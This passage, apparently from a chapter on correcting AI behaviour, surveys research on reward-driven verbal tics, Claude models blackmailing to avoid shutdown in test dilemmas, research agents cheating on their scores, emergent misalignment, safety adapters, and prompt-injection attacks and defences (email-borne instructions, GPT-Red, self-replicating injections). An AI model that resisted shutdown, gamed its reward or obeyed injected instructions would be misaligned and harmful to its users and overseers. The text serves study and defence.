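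$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

times as high with the Nerdy personality as without it.

The prompt explained part of the difference, but the goblins had also multiplied from one model to the next, which pointed to training. OpenAI used Codex to compare the scores that replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" received during reinforcement learning with the scores of replies to the same task that didn't contain them. For a reward $R$ and a dataset $D$, one way to write this comparison is

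$$u_D=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in D}\Big[\bar R(x,\text{with the word})-\bar R(x,\text{without it})\Big]$$

where $\bar R$ is the average score. It is important to compare replies to the same task, because a question about a fantasy game will produce goblins whatever the reward. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It gave higher scores to replies with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI does not say how much higher, but reinforcement learning can turn a small difference into a strong habit over many updates.

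The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, which left the mentions of goblins in other conversations unexplained. OpenAI tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The same weights produce both kinds of reply, so rewarding a style in one setting can easily strengthen it in another.

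The habit could then pass into later training data. Developers often reuse a model's own replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and if those replies mention goblins, the next round of training reinforces the tic even where no reward favours it. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

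The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the goblin mentions is strong but indirect. OpenAI does not report a training run that removed only that reward, which would show how many of the mentions it caused.

The shop could use the same method if it trained its own model on customer ratings. It would collect many replies to the lamp question and check whether those that wrongly promised a refund scored higher than those that stated 14 days. If so, more training with the same reward would make the problem worse.

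### Four fixes for one habit

OpenAI made four changes, and only two of them address how the models learned the habit.

| Fix | What it changes | Result OpenAI gives |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 | Stops the prompt that brought out most of the goblins | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Removing the reward that favoured creature words | Later training runs | None |
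| Filtering training data that contained creature words | Later training runs | None |
| Adding an instruction to Codex | GPT-5.5's replies in Codex | None |

Because the Nerdy personality accounted for two thirds of the goblin mentions, retiring it would have reduced them sharply even if the model itself had not improved. GPT-5.5 gives a better idea of how much of the behaviour remained, because it never had a Nerdy personality. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

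OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the goblin references. Employees noticed them immediately when they tested the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the prompt as a stopgap. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and told the model not to mention a list of creatures, or any other animals, unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI has published a command that runs Codex without the instruction, so outsiders can measure the instruction's effect.

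OpenAI could not simply roll the model back, as it had with the flattering update to GPT-4o, because the references to goblins had built up over several releases. A version from before they appeared would have lacked all the improvements since. Only a model trained entirely after the reward was removed and the data filtered will show whether those changes worked. That model should also still be able to write a story about a goblin when asked, which a crude filter might prevent.

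### Training on the failure or on the reasons

Sometimes a model misbehaves because its training left something out. In 2025 Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could act on their own, and some of them, including Claude 4 models, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such actions. Training for other abilities might have generalised badly. Or the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, might not have prepared the models to act on their own, so they drew on text about AIs in their training data, much of it science fiction.

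The researchers think the last explanation is largely right. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training had applied more to the Claude character than to the model. Behaviour also improved during further reinforcement learning, which they take as evidence against the other two explanations. But those runs used only harmlessness tasks, so they are weak evidence about the effects of training for other abilities.

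The researchers then tried several ways to fix the problem in Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions in three tests, in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Amount | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI does nothing wrong | 30 million tokens | 15% |
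| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chats advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The first attempt had surprisingly little effect, although every example showed an AI declining an opportunity much like those in the tests. To generate replies that included the AI's reasons, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt, such as to be transparent and leave final decisions to humans, then removed them before training.

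The chats in the last row are the least like the tests, because the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about dilemmas like those in the tests. It also produced the best overall score on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour, while training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have had the same problem. Anthropic trained it on the test-like dilemmas and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is less reliable than the experiment.

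Training a model on cases like those in a test can therefore stop the test from working as a warning sign without making the model much safer. The researchers still think direct training makes sense for narrow problems, such as weakness to a particular jailbreak.

The quality of the replies also mattered. In the last step of preparing the advice chats, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, almost as high as with no added training.

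Some improvement was possible without examples of good behaviour. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, much as Slocum and colleagues had implanted facts. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents also affect what a model learns afterwards. Two models given the same alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents. A set of corrective examples that works on one model may therefore teach another model something else.

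Anthropic has since become more cautious about how broadly these methods work. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team now devotes more of its work to finding the causes of unwanted behaviour by examining a model's internal activity. The statement reflects experience with many training efforts but gives no measured rate. It is still a reason for caution about *Teaching Claude Why*, whose best results came from trying many versions of the data.

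A thousand corrected conversations about lamps are therefore not enough to stop the shop's assistant giving way to hopeful customers. The training data should also include other kinds of pressure and explain why the rule applies. The shop should leave some kinds of pressure out of the data so that it can test whether the assistant follows the rule in situations it wasn't trained on.

### AI agents that search for fixes

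Finding training data that generalises takes many attempts, which AI agents can make cheaply. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a system in which five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel on one failure. Each agent reads the research literature, proposes a training method, trains a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes and receives a score. It keeps trying for up to 48 hours. The researchers applied the system to ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, prompt injection and invented facts.

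They designed the score so that an agent could not do well by improving on just one test. For each failure they chose three to five benchmarks. If the untrained model scores $s_b^0$ on benchmark $b$ and the trained one scores $s_b$, where 1 is perfect, the share of the gap that training closes is

$$c_b=\frac{s_b-s_b^0}{1-s_b^0}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another would have an ordinary average of 42.5% but a geometric mean of only 20%.

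The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all cases they reduced the unwanted behaviour in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Kutasov and colleagues had a similar result when they trained on cases like their own test.

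The agents also did better than people. On deception, their best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the methods of six experienced researchers. The comparison favoured the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also somewhat too high because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore see the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine.

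Anthropic reports a further trial on a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

These scores do not rule out side effects. The system rejected a method only if the model clearly did worse on one of three tests, which covered general knowledge, arithmetic problems and following instructions. It would have missed small losses on those tests and any losses elsewhere. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the gains did persist after reinforcement learning, but on tasks chosen to encourage harmless behaviour. A developer who corrects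 a habit and then trains the model to be a better programmer should test for the habit again.

A reward also gives the agents an incentive to cheat. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts, or 2.4%. Anyone who uses agents to search for a fix needs to deny them access to the final test, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Damage from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things the training data didn't cover. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured this in publicly shared fine-tuned models. They compared each with the official instruction-following model of the same family and averaged the changes in percentage points.

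| Ability | 8 models based on Llama-3.2-1B | 4 models based on Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

The collection includes some models that their developers deliberately made less safe, and one Llama model that never received the official instruction training. Without that Llama model, the Llama models' average loss in refusing harmful requests falls to 3.1 points, but the loss in knowledge and reasoning is still 9.0 points. The models are small by current standards, and larger ones may lose less.

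A stranger side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly across many unrelated subjects. A model trained only on bad financial advice might begin to lie about other things. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from the more familiar problem of a model becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have found emergent misalignment in different model families and sizes, and even after training only a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of addition to a weight matrix. They still disagree about why such a small weight update can have broad effects.

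A developer must also distinguish this effect from ordinary damage, because a model that has merely become incoherent can look misaligned. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures how much each model has changed from its starting point on eight kinds of misbehaviour. It also measures the model's abilities, coherence and refusals, and compares each harmful training set with a harmless one of the same kind.

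Adjusting the training schedule does not seem to be enough to stop training on a narrow task from worsening a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong examples of runs that learned the task equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere. They had more success using the model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. A developer may therefore be able to tell in advance which subjects to check.

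A more direct remedy is to stop the model from using certain internal directions while it learns. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions that seem to represent a misaligned character. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these directions, software can remove them from the model's intermediate vector $h$ with

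$$h' = h-UU^{T}h$$

This is the same kind of projection that AlphaEdit uses to protect stored facts, but applied to the model's activity during training. Removing the misaligned directions reduced broadly misaligned replies from 27.7% to 0.0%, and the replies became more coherent. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the misaligned directions to a model that had not had the harmful training made it broadly misaligned too.

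The result is good evidence that these directions cause the problem, at least in the models tested. Another team also reduced the problem in models of two other sizes. But applying the projection to the weight updates instead of the activity had no effect, so it matters where the projection is applied. A developer would also need to find the directions first and check that the model still learns what the training was meant to teach.

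Emergent misalignment is mainly a risk when training data contains bad behaviour, so corrected conversations about returns should be much less dangerous. But carelessly written corrections could include some wrong replies, and the goblins example shows that a developer can reward a habit without knowing it.

### Small additions that can be removed

Full retraining of a large model takes months and can disrupt everything the model does. Several researchers have looked for a small addition that developers can attach to a model between releases and remove if it causes problems.

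Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, place a learned prefix of 50 vectors in front of each request. They train these vectors directly, rather than writing an instruction for the model to turn into vectors, and leave the model's own weights unchanged. For Llama-2-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the prefix contains 204,800 numbers, equal to about 0.003% of the model's parameter count.

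The prefix first learns to make the model imitate replies from a safer one. The researchers need only the safer model's replies for this, so they can use it without access to its weights. They then form pairs from a safer reply $y_w$ and the original model's reply $y_l$, and discard pairs in which the difference is small or the safer reply is still harmful. With $\pi_P$ for the model with the prefix and $\pi$ for the model without it, training minimises

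$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_P(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_P(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls when the prefix makes the safer reply more likely and the other one less likely. This method is called direct preference optimisation. Used alone, it made the text worse, while imitation alone made it only slightly safer.

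*TRACE* and *Safety Direction Adapter* instead aim to restore safety that a model lost during fine-tuning. Both use low-rank adapters, which store the change to a weight matrix as two thin matrices whose product is that change, $\Delta W=BA$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for a full change.

*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) trains an adapter on a model while steadily damaging that model. The software trains the model for one step on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples. It then freezes the model and trains the adapter for one step to restore refusals while preserving ordinary answers. Repeating this many times produces an adapter that works on models with different amounts of damage. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can then add the same adapter to every customer's model built on the same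 base, in about half a second.

Han and Takahashi's adapter requires no training at all. They run the official model on harmful and harmless prompts, take the difference between its average internal vectors for the two groups, and scale this to a length of 1 to get a direction $v$. They then change each chosen weight matrix by

$$\Delta W=\lambda\,v\,(v^{T}W)$$

For any input $k$, this adds $\lambda v(v^{T}Wk)$ to the output, which multiplies the part of the output along $v$ by $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.2$, as in most of the main tests, the model's signal for a harmful request becomes 20% stronger in each of these matrices. Computing the directions takes one or two minutes on a single older GPU. The version with a separate direction for each layer stores about 230,000 numbers for Llama-3.2-1B, equal to 0.02% of the model's parameter count.

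| Addition | Gain in safety | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | Much less toxic text, and gender bias close to the safer model's | Text about as fluent as the safer model's |
| TRACE | Safe replies to harmful requests rose from 1–20% to 94–100% | At most 1.7 points lower on summaries, database queries and maths |
| Safety Direction Adapter, Llama-3.2-1B | Up about 8.5 points | Little change |

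The gains are not comparable because each team started with different models and measured different failures. TRACE's gains are large partly because its developers had deliberately damaged most of the models. It still clearly outperformed earlier repair methods in the hardest cases. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 1,000 harmful examples, 11% of its replies were safe. The best rival method raised this to 23%, and TRACE raised it to 100%. When the harmful examples were mixed with ordinary ones, an earlier method called SafeDelta did about as well as TRACE, and slightly better on Qwen.

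The small losses on TRACE don't rule out an increase in unnecessary refusals, because its tasks, like the general-knowledge exam in PatchBench, would hardly reveal one. Han and Takahashi measured refusals of harmless requests, and their results depend on the model. On Llama, the adapter more than restored the safety lost in fine-tuning. The Qwen models had mostly become too reluctant to answer, and strengthening their response to harmful requests is a poor remedy for that. They became safer than the official model, but the trade-off with harmless requests and general ability was sharper. On some models, changing only the harmless prompts used to compute $v$ could turn a side effect from a gain into a loss.

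The researchers tested fixed lists of prompts and do not claim that the adapter withstands attackers who adapt to it. Publishing the adapter also carries a risk, because someone with the direction and the model's weights could subtract the direction to weaken refusals.

The learned prefix did much better than the written instruction "Generate safe responses", which barely helped. It also matched the gains of low-rank adapters with about 200 times fewer parameters. But its parameters need not correspond to words, so nobody can check the prefix by reading it.

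All three additions depend on a better model. The prefix copies a safer one, and the two adapters rely on the original model having been safe before fine-tuning. The additions suit a company that has to repair many damaged copies or bring an old release closer to a newer one. They don't remove the cause of a behaviour, so if OpenAI had used an adapter to suppress mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5 but kept the reward and the contaminated data, the next model would probably have learned the behaviour again.

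A temporary fix can still supply training material for the permanent one. A developer can use a working patch as Kutasov and colleagues used their extra instructions, checking the replies it produces and then training on them. The shop could collect replies in which its patched assistant politely holds to 14 days, then train a model on them to do the same without the patch.

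## Fixing prompt injection in agents

Prompt injection is harder to fix than a model's habit, such as mentioning goblins, because the attacker can rewrite the injection after every fix. It can also do more damage when the model is an agent, because an agent can act through tools such as email or a payment system.

### How an email becomes an instruction

Suppose the shop connects its assistant to the company inbox, and the owner asks for a summary of the latest email. The model writes a function call, a line of text that makes the software fetch the email and add it to the context. The model may then write the summary or another function call. If the email contains an instruction to forward the customer list to a certain address, the model may write a call that does so, and the software will send the list.

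Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google's account of protecting its own models, write the model's output at this point as

$$y=M\big(\text{combine}(x_{\text{user}},\,d_{\text{priv}},\,x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x_{\text{user}}$ the user's request, $d_{\text{priv}}$ any private information in the context and $x_{\text{adv}}$ the attacker's text. The trouble arises because the model receives all three as a single sequence of tokens and processes them with the same weights, whereas an ordinary program can keep its commands apart from its data.

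Developers label each part of the sequence with its source and train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks anything a tool returns. But the label is only another input, and the model has to learn how much weight to give it. Ignoring every instruction in an email would make an assistant less useful, because its owner may well want it to do what a supplier asks. Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

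### Warnings and markers in the context

The quickest fix is to add more text to the prompt. Shi and colleagues tested several defences on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In their test, the conversation already contained the user's passport number, and the user asked the model to summarise a calendar invitation that contained a prompt injection. The attack succeeded if the model copied the passport number into the shared calendar event, where the attacker could read it.

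Three automated attack programs prepared injections against Gemini without the defence, then prepared them again with the defence in place. The table shows the highest success rate any of them achieved.

| Defence | Attacks prepared without it | Attacks prepared against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and examples of injections, before the invitation | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Markers throughout the untrusted text ("spotlighting") | 75.2% | 82.4% |
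| Rewording of the invitation by another model | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning after the invitation | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Check of the model's action against the user's request alone | 0.4% | 3.0% |

With no defence, the best attack succeeded every time. The warning not to reveal the user's private information did far better than the other additions to the context. It came after the untrusted text, whereas the examples came before it. Shi and colleagues think the position made much of the difference, which fits the earlier finding that models meet more requirements when the prompt repeats them at the end. However, the warning would interfere when a user wants the agent to send a passport number to an airline.

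The check in the last row uses a separate model that sees the user's request and the agent's proposed action but not the invitation, so an attacker has no direct way to influence it. Shi and colleagues caution that both the warning and the checks probably work better on this simple task, in which the attacker needs only one extra function call, than they would against a longer attack.

A low rate in the right-hand column can also mean that the attack programs adapted badly. One filter, which looked at the retrieved text and the model's reply, let through 68.2% of attacks prepared without it but only 14.8% of those prepared against it. An attacker could still use the first kind, so 68.2% is the better guide to that filter's strength.

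*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel. The researchers gave attackers more computing power and fitted the attack method to each defence. The benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. A competition with over 500 participants also produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

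Nasr and colleagues did not test Google's warning, so it might hold up better than these two. But the 10.8% against it is only the best result from three attack programs, and a more persistent attacker could probably do better.

### Training Gemini on successful attacks

Adversarial training aims to make the model itself better at ignoring injections. For Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues first created varied conversations in which an agent used tools and had private information in its context. Their attack programs then supplied thousands of injections that had fooled the model.

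Each example also needed a good reply. The researchers ran the model with the warning in place, kept its replies to attacks that failed, and used the check on the model's actions to discard any that still followed the attacker. They then fine-tuned the model on these replies and added reinforcement learning. The approach suggested earlier for the shop also uses a temporary fix to produce training material for a permanent one.

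The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar task tests whether the training also works for a tool it didn't cover. The next table gives success rates for attacks prepared against each model, with no other defence in place.

| Task | Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
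| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points. But an attacker can choose the most effective attack program, and TAP still succeeded in more than half of the email conversations and almost all of the calendar ones. Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in other ways too, so the training may not account for the whole change. The researchers suspect that the newer model's greater capability partly offset the training's benefit against attacks written in ordinary language.

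Shi and colleagues first tried 1,799 prompts containing injections prepared against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They say they would have overestimated how robust Gemini 2.5 was if they had stopped there.

On the calendar task, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against training alone, 10.8% against the warning alone on the older model, and 6.2% against both together. The warning therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement on this task. Training helped more on email, the tool it covered, and unlike the warning, it doesn't forbid the agent to share private data when the user asks. The trained model also matched other leading models on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences, although such a score could miss narrower side effects.

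Other trained defences have also failed against adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, including StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train models to resist prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers, which mainly targets jailbreaks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the originally reported attack success rates were mostly near zero. They considered none of the defences robust.

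### The Atlas update of December 2025

If attackers keep changing their methods, a developer can keep looking for new attacks and retraining the model against them. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 22, 2025) describes one round of this work.

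OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the agent. This model has an advantage over outside attackers because it can see the agent's private reasoning. It found a new class of successful injections. In a demonstration, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a malicious email in the inbox and instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

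OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent's model, called a checkpoint, prioritizing attacks that the current agents failed to resist. It released this checkpoint to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. According to OpenAI, records of successful attacks also show where to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. The company can respond in the same way to attacks it sees in real use.

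The post gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how well the new checkpoint resists the new attacks, or whether the training or the other safeguards helped more. It does show that a company can treat a class of attacks as an incident and ship a changed model before its next major release. OpenAI doesn't expect prompt injection ever to be fully "solved".

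Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Fortune that this kind of testing can catch obvious failures but does not "change the underlying dynamic". He wanted clearer boundaries on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). The evidence from Gemini supports his concern, but OpenAI was about to try adversarial training on a much larger scale.

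### GPT-Red and its defenders

In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, an internal-only model trained to attack other models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain how they used self-play to train it together with a varied group of defenders.

In each round, one defender receives an ordinary task and GPT-Red receives a harmful goal, such as getting the defender to send out simulated private data. GPT-Red can change only something a real outsider might control, such as the body of an email or part of a web page. It can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. The training software rejects attacks that break the rules, runs the defender with the final attack in place, and scores both models.

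The exact scores vary by task, but a simplified version captures the idea. Let $v$ be 1 if the attack follows the rules, $s$ be 1 if it achieves its goal and $t$ be 1 if the defender completes the user's task, with each of them 0 otherwise. The rewards are then

$$R_{\text{attacker}}=v\,s,\qquad R_{\text{defender}}=(1-s)\,t$$

A defender that refuses to do anything earns no reward, because it leaves the user's task unfinished. After each round, reinforcement learning updates both GPT-Red, the attacker, and the defenders. Once the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another to keep earning rewards. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Training against several defenders made it look for each one's particular weaknesses.

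In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders that trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those that trained against attackers with fixed weights. OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models.

On a replica of a 2025 prompt injection contest, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked an AI agent that managed a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

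When GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's announcement, also called *GPT-Red* (2026), gives three results for the version called GPT-5.6 Sol:

- It failed one sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark as the company's best production model from four months earlier.
- Attacks called "fake chain-of-thought", after the reasoning that models write before answering, had succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. They now succeed less than 10% of the time.
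- It failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000.

These are large improvements, but all three results concern direct injections, in which a message to the model tries to override higher-priority instructions. The owner of the lamp could attempt one by typing into the shop's chat window. An attack in an email that the assistant reads while working for somebody else is an indirect injection. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 97% on several of its indirect injection benchmarks for developer tools and browsing.

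OpenAI also tested whether the model had become robust by refusing too much. It says normal capabilities were unaffected and the gains don't come from refusing legitimate requests by default. The announcement gives no refusal rates, so the side effects are hard to compare with those of other fixes.

### Why a new attacker may do better

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red's attacks, so the 0.05% shows mainly that the training achieved its aim. Another attacker may try things that GPT-Red never did. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the new attacker's attempts are of unfamiliar kinds, the overall success rate is

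$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a+\varepsilon\,b$$

where $a$ is the success rate of familiar attacks and $b$ that of unfamiliar ones. GPT-Red's results give an estimate of $a$ but say nothing about $b$. Suppose that 10% of the attempts are unfamiliar and half of those succeed. With $a=0.05\%$, the overall rate is about 5%, or 100 times GPT-Red's. An attacker who notices which attempts work can then drop the rest, and the rate rises towards 50%.

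OpenAI therefore kept some attacks and tasks out of GPT-5.6's training. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held out one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents. These are the results for indirect injections:

| Test | What GPT-5.6 had not trained on | Result |
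|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks and tasks | GPT-Red's strongest attacks, some sets of tasks, and all coding-agent tasks | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the replica of the 2025 contest | The contest's scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the original contest | The human attacks | None succeeded |

The researchers chose the held-out attacks from ones that had worked before, so GPT-5.6 would probably resist a larger share of ordinary injections. Grading errors also keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests. Even so, the first row shows how far performance can fall when attacks are stronger or tasks are less familiar.

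In the contest replica, the attacker could adapt to GPT-5.6, which ran without the other safeguards that surround it in real use, but the attacker was still GPT-Red. The human attacks did not come from GPT-Red, but their writers could not revise them after seeing GPT-5.6's responses. The perfect score is therefore similar to Google's encouraging result with old injections, which made Gemini 2.5 look more resistant than it was. A more informative test would let people, or an attacker trained by another organisation, practise on GPT-5.6 itself.

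GPT-Red beat the human testers by a wide margin in the contest, so a model that resists it has passed a hard test. But Wallace and colleagues point out that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. They also trained it less on attacks that use images or take several turns.

Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that on September 25 OpenAI disclosed another class of attack, in which agents copy injections into their own emails and files, spreading them like a computer worm. OpenAI observed this only in simulations and plans to train future models to resist it. Outside commentators advised companies to limit which agents can write to files or send messages.

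### Limits outside the model

Limits on an agent's function calls work even if the model follows an injected instruction. Software checks each call before carrying it out and blocks any that the policy doesn't allow. Some systems work out from the user's request which tools the agent will need. Others track where each piece of information came from, so that an agent can send money only to an account the user named.

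*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such limits with other defences on five models. The attacker could see only whether an injection had worked, and refined its attacks over six rounds. The table shows results for the small model GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo's tasks, and how the defences affected ordinary work when there was no attack.

| Defence | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Loss in ordinary tasks completed |
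|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | – |
| PIGuard (filters injections out of retrieved text) | 28.0% | A quarter to a half |
| ProtectAI (filters injections out of retrieved text) | 15.4% | A quarter to a half |
| Progent (limits tool use) | 7.7% | At most 7 percentage points |
| DRIFT (limits tool use and screens retrieved text) | 6.4% | 18 percentage points |

PIGuard had blocked every one of the benchmark's fixed attacks. The limits held up better because rewording an injection doesn't change which actions the policy allows. However, they can also stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. On Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT cut the share of these tasks completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL, which tracks where information comes from, gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

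*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from a small test of a limit enforced outside the model. Attack success was 4.2% before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards, which suggests that the adaptation achieved little. A stronger attacker could still do better.

An attack's chance of success also depends on how specific the user's request is. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" states the action and all its details. "Pay the bill in this file" requires the agent to get the amount and the recipient from the file, and "do everything on my to-do list" requires it to get even the actions from the text it reads. Ma and colleagues found that on GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded on 87.5% of the most open requests and on 43.3% and 63.9% of the two more specific kinds. With Progent,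 DRIFT or ROPE, another system that tracks information, the attack succeeded on at most 11% of requests of any kind.

These systems often protected the most open-ended requests by giving the agent read-only access. The agent can then read a to-do list but can't carry out any task that changes something. In related advice, OpenAI tells Atlas users to avoid requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

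Developers can relax these limits by having the agent ask the user for confirmation. Atlas asks before certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI also recommends keeping the agent logged out of websites unless the task requires logging in, which leaves an attacker with less to steal or misuse.

Asking the user to confirm an action helps only if the user notices the problem. Most people would stop a letter of resignation to their chief executive, but they might approve a supplier's invoice with one changed account number. If an injection gets past the model 4% of the time and the user approves 10% of the resulting requests, the attack succeeds 0.4% of the time, assuming the two failures are independent. They may not be, because an injection plausible enough to fool the model may also produce a request that looks plausible to the user. Someone who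 has to approve dozens of actions a day will also probably stop reading them closely.

The software should decide when to ask, because a model can learn to stop asking, as Sonnet 4.6 did in the experiments by Liang and colleagues.

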